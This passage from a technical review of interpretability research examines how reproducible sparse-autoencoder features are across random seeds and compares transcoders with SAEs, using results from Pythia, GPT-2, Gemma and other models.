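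This is good evidence for a common core of features, but the core is small compared with the largest SAEs. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or about 2% of an SAE with 131,072 latents. Peng and colleagues also did not compare SAEs trained with different seeds.

### High average similarity

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply more directly to the seed study in *Position*, arguing that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs and try to improve it. If every new SAE has different features, someone has to interpret them all again, and findings about one SAE may not carry over to the next. Song and colleagues accept that an SAE may be only a useful decomposition, but think it is much more useful if its parts are stable.

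Their measure is the average similarity of the decoder vectors after one-to-one matching:

(1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder vectors of the i-th matched pair. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached an average of 0.80. This is compatible with only 42% of latents being shared, because an average does not determine how many pairs pass a cutoff. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half the pairs pass a cutoff of 0.7. The seed study also requires the encoder vectors to match, a condition Song and colleagues do not impose.

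The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the similarities were higher than in the half-and-half example. Their SAEs had half as many latents as those in the main seed experiment and decomposed the residual stream instead of an MLP's output. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is an achievable value rather than a typical one.

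Latents that fire more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest. Similar vectors also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the explanations of matched latents agreed, and the average was 8.3 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct the data exactly with k latents per token, and that different combinations of k activations never produce the same vector. If the data cover enough combinations, the two sets of decoder vectors must be the same apart from their order and scale. Real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn the same features.

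SAEs trained on the same data can differ from one another even when each finds close matches for the data's true features. Song and colleagues showed this by training SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data generated from 80 known features. The average similarity between the true features and their matches in each SAE was 0.95, but the average similarity between two SAEs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs use the extra latents differently. Disagreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that there are no true features.

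On one point the studies conflict. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. (They also cite the seed study's 30% as a result for standard SAEs, though it came from TopK SAEs.)

### Different directions in the same space

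A latent without a counterpart may still represent information that the other SAE has captured in a different way, since the two sets of latents may span the same space even when their individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE has three latents whose decoder vectors lie along three perpendicular axes, and another has a latent that points midway between them, in the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its cosine similarity with each axis is 1/√3, or 0.577, so it has no match at a cutoff of 0.7. The first SAE can still produce this direction exactly by activating its three latents equally.

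Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. This test is more lenient than the seed study's because it ignores the encoder.

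Individual unstable latents had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstructions, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. However, these results are averages over all tokens, and a latent that fires rarely can have a large effect on the few tokens where it fires.

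Unstable latents often respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to". Among latents with good detection scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the unstable latents of different SAEs spanned similar spaces. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable decoder vectors also accounted well for those of the other SAEs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one SAE's decoder vectors worked almost as well on another's. The unstable vectors were effectively spread over about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so this similarity is less surprising than it would be if they spanned only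 a few directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with artificial features. They placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to cause instability. They acknowledge that it does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

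If they are right about the general pattern, an SAE trained with a different seed loses less information than the 42% figure might suggest. Treating each unstable latent as a unit of the language model would still be a mistake, because another run would divide the same space differently.

### Stability and reconstruction

The comparison of SAE designs by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the seed study's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but the stability has a drawback. The table shows results for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero.

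| SAE design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for the TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. Greater stability does not always come with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

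The effect of size is less clear than in the seed study. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 8% to 5% on layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose's statement that SAEs diverge as they grow doesn't hold for every model and layer, at least by this measure.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in their main GPT-2 setting fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

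Measuring stability also reveals a problem that explanation scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had high detection scores, much as Heap and colleagues had found. The stable latents in the trained model therefore probably depend on something GPT-2 has learned.

### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

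One way to get more reproducible features is to combine several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 vectors that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the method requires training all the original SAEs first, and some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training.

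Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, it raised the proportion of live latents that counted as shared, under a strict criterion like the seed study's, from under 2% to about 35%. But with k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

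They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream to push the model's text towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13% with the penalised SAE. However, this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because the pipeline produced no valid explanation for them. It produced one for every latent sampled from the ordinary SAE.

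More training data also makes features more reproducible, even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the seed study's criterion to compare SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens.

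These figures may not be directly comparable with those for different seeds, because the two SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely. If they did start from the same weights, most of their features still did not match.

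## Do transcoders give better features than sparse autoencoders?

Transcoder latents are easier to explain than the latents of SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs, by every explanation score EleutherAI used. With an added linear path, transcoders also preserve the language model's predictions better. It is less clear that they reveal more of what an MLP computes. In later tests, many of their most active latents were close copies of single neurons, and many of the others changed with the random seed.

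### From compressing to imitating

Whereas an SAE on an MLP's output reconstructs that output from itself, a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, credit two earlier groups with the idea but were the first to explore it in detail. They minimised this loss:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input, T(x) is the transcoder's output and z is the vector of latent activations. The penalty is the same as in the older SAE design.

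Their purpose was to trace circuits, the chains of internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how a latent for Polish surnames in the first affects a latent in the second. The signal passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so an effect measured on one text may not hold on another. If transcoders replace the MLPs, latent i in an earlier layer contributes this amount directly to latent j in a later one:

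zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the earlier latent's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector and eⱼ is the later latent's encoder vector. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 2. Only the activation depends on the text, so the 0.4 describes the connection for all inputs. The formula covers only the direct path at a single token. Paths through attention need an extra term, and Dunefsky and colleagues did not try to explain why the model attends where it does.

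In one test on GPT-2 small, they worked out what a latent detects before reading any text that activates it. They traced its connections back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations. The texts that activate it confirmed the guess.

Dunefsky and colleagues found only a small advantage for transcoders over SAEs. They judged 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Transcoders also preserved the predictions of three language models at least as well as SAEs did at equal sparsity. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

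### The skip path

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK and added a linear path from input to output. They call the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

W₁ and b₁ form the encoder, W₂ and b₂ form the decoder, and W_skip is the new path.

The reason for adding it is that having only k active latents limits how the output can respond to small changes in x. If a change in x is too small to affect which latents are active, the sparse part of the output changes by W₂ˢW₁ˢ times that change, where W₂ˢ and W₁ˢ contain only the columns and rows of the active latents. This product has rank at most k, so such changes can move the sparse part in at most k independent directions. In Pythia 160M with k = 32, that is at most 32 directions out of 768.

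An MLP also behaves roughly like a linear map near any given input, but usually one of much higher rank, so a few latents approximate it poorly. W_skip can have a rank of up to 768, and it can supply the part of the MLP's response that is the same for all inputs, leaving the latents to model how the response varies. It adds only about 590,000 parameters to the 50 million in the encoder and decoder.

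The drawback is that W_skip is itself unexplained. Explanation scores cover only the latents, so they don't measure anything the MLP does that the skip path reproduces. Paulo and colleagues left analyzing this path to future work.

### The comparison with SAEs

Paulo and colleagues trained all three kinds of sparse coder on MLPs in Pythia 160M. On three larger models, they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders. Each sparse coder was trained on 8 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored about 500 latents from each, or 50 for the slower simulation score. To measure how well a sparse coder preserves the language model, the researchers replaced the MLP's output with the sparse coder's and recorded the percentage increase in cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

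| Language model | k | Sparse coder | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| | | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| | | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | Not given | 1.46 |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
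| Pythia 410M | 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| | | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| | | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On Pythia 160M with k = 32, most of the improvement in explanation scores came from replacing the SAE with a plain transcoder, and the skip path added only one or two points. The skip path mattered more for the language model's loss. The plain transcoder increased the loss more than the SAE did, but a transcoder with the skip path increased it less. The plain transcoder increased the loss even more with k = 64, which is odd because more active latents should improve the approximation. This may have been a poor training run.

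The skip transcoder beat the SAE on every measure in all four language models. Its lead in explanation scores was smallest on Gemma 2 2B, at about four points, but on that model it increased the loss by only a third as much as the SAE did. Explanations of transcoder latents also stayed accurate at weaker activations than explanations of SAE latents did.

Shortcuts in the fuzzing test, like the one Chen found in the positions of the marks, cannot explain all of this. The skip transcoders also scored highest on detection, which uses no marks.

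The averages may also mislead because they give every latent equal weight, however often it fires. For example, in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), two of them from EleutherAI, tried to eliminate weak activations, which are often hard to interpret, by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. The average explanation score rose, but the binary skip transcoders also had more latents that fired extremely often, including one that fired on over half of all tokens with no recognisable pattern.

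When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by firing frequency, binary skip transcoders often scored lower than ordinary ones on SmolLM2 135M, but they still scored higher in a single run on the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Binary sparse coders also increased the language model's loss more, and Quirke and colleagues do not recommend them for most purposes. They still consider skip transcoders the best starting point, citing the 2025 comparison.

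Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the latents of SAEs and skip transcoders fire, so the transcoders' lead over SAEs probably does not come from SAEs having more meaningless latents that fire often.

A more serious possibility is that MLP inputs are easier to interpret than MLP outputs. A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, while the encoder of an SAE on the output takes the output, so the two differ in what they encode as well as in their objective. For this reason, Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE on the MLP's input in their blind test, and the transcoder led by only 41 to 38. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but the EleutherAI comparison had no such control. It shows that transcoders give more explainable latents than SAEs on MLP outputs, without showing how much of the gain comes from imitating the MLP.

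The blind test offers some evidence that transcoders are not just better at detecting single words. Only 6 of the transcoder's 41 interpretable latents seemed to fire on one token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the SAE's 38.

The methods scored similarly on other measures. In sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, skip transcoders did about as well as SAEs, with a small lead in later layers. Feature absorption was also similar, though the results were noisy. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be good for tracing circuits because of their lower error, but they ran no circuit experiments.

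### EleutherAI's recommendations

Paulo and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers shift their focus from SAEs trained on MLP outputs to transcoders, with or without the skip path. Their results support this, at least for researchers who want latents that are easy to explain. The case is stronger for skip transcoders, because transcoders without the skip path preserved Pythia's predictions less well than SAEs did.

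They also suggest that anyone planning to train several sparse coders on one model should consider transcoders on its MLPs instead of SAEs on the residual stream. This suggestion has much less support, because their table contains no residual-stream SAEs. They argue that training SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream wastes computation because those SAEs learn very similar features, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. They cite *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) for this difference.

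Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B by choosing the one-to-one pairing that minimised the squared differences between SAE weights. They then had a language model compare the descriptions of the paired latents. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first ten layers, but many did in later layers, where the similarity faded over about five layers. The main experiments used residual-stream SAEs, so they give little evidence about whether neighbouring MLPs have different features.

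Even the similarity in the residual stream may partly reflect how Google DeepMind trained these Gemma Scope SAEs. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore say in the seed study that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on the shared seed.

If so, the effect involves more than latents keeping their original positions, since Balagansky and colleagues found large differences when they compared latents at the same position without matching them first. Repeating the experiment with different seeds would show how much of the similarity remains.

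Redundancy between layers would not by itself be a reason to prefer transcoders, since a researcher could instead train residual-stream SAEs on every fifth layer. The two tools also describe different things. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the stream after the MLP has added its output. But the identity matrix only copies what was already in the stream, so the latents still describe only the MLP's contribution.

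### Who uses transcoders

Researchers have adopted transcoders mainly for tracing circuits. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built their circuit-tracing method on transcoders, including a version whose latents can write to several later layers. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's SAE collection, includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoder circuits to study whether Qwen-3 models plan words in advance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", and its circuit includes latents for "accountant", the word that should follow. Setting such latents to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Unlike an explanation score, this result is evidence that the latents affect the model's behaviour.

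### Tests with known answers and image models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which features an SAE or transcoder should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model that provides a reference answer. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at a token, and most of them respond to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure an SAE assumes.

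They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8. They then compared every neuron's output vector with its closest match among each model's decoder vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had lower reconstruction error (0.01 versus 0.038).

This suggests that the transcoder's objective helps. An SAE with the correct decoder vectors was possible here, but training did not produce one. The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the form of the MLP it imitated, but it also did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed k or used other sparsity rules. The main limitation is that the model is small, and its features are much simpler than those of a large model.

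Results from an image generator were less striking. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared transcoders and SAEs that differed only in their objective at three layers of FLUX.1, separately for the parts that process text and images. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction errors were similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six cases. Mazur and colleagues preferred transcoders mostly because transcoders let researchers trace connections through MLPs.

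### Copies of neurons

The small model's neurons are good features by design, so a method that recovers them has succeeded. In an ordinary model, recovering neurons is more awkward, because researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders as alternatives to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that transcoders often recover neurons there. Shabalin also co-wrote the 2025 comparison.

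They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 9% of the latents in one transcoder met a similarity cutoff of 0.6, but they produced 64% of the activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 83%. Such latents are much less common in early layers.

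Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the remaining latents capture anything the MLP does. They compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input, using the same kind of local linear map as in the argument for the skip path. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two maps was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with the neuron copies alone, but only 0.05 with the other latents alone. The formula for the transcoder's map has no skip term, so these results may not hold for skip transcoders.

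They also tested whether transcoders depend on the random seed by comparing pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer. By a criterion like the seed study's, the pairs shared about 30% of their latents when each transcoder had 32,768, but only about 2% when each had a million. Most of the shared latents were copies of neurons, except in the largest transcoders, where just under half were.

Transcoder features also depend on the random seed, though they may do so slightly less than SAE features. With 262,144 latents, about 8% were shared between transcoders trained with different seeds, compared with 5% between SAEs trained on the same MLP's output.

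These percentages may be low partly because training was short. The TopK transcoders saw about 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used, and the seed study found that longer training increases the overlap. Many of the latents that did not copy neurons were still close to their random starting weights.

The result also depends on the type of transcoder. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 were shared and only 13,000 were copies of neurons. Most of the reproducible latents must therefore be something other than neuron copies, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are.

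If so many useful latents are copies of neurons, the neurons themselves might work just as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear correction to their combined output. This preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Neurons also matched or beat transcoders on 113 sparse-probing tasks.

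Transcoder latents were still noticeably easier to interpret than neurons across the whole range of activations, though the two were about equal at their strongest activations. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". For 1,500 pairs in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the pair 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never contained it.

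Shabalin and Piotrowski's advice is more cautious than the 2025 paper's. They recommend against narrow transcoders, and in practice against any transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs. They want researchers to compare new methods with the most active neurons, and to concentrate on latents that reappear across seeds and agree with the MLP's own computation. They also suggest, but have not yet tested, that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a more promising basis for tracing circuits because they copy fewer neurons and use fewer resources. The 2025 paper had advised researchers to move away from these SAEs.
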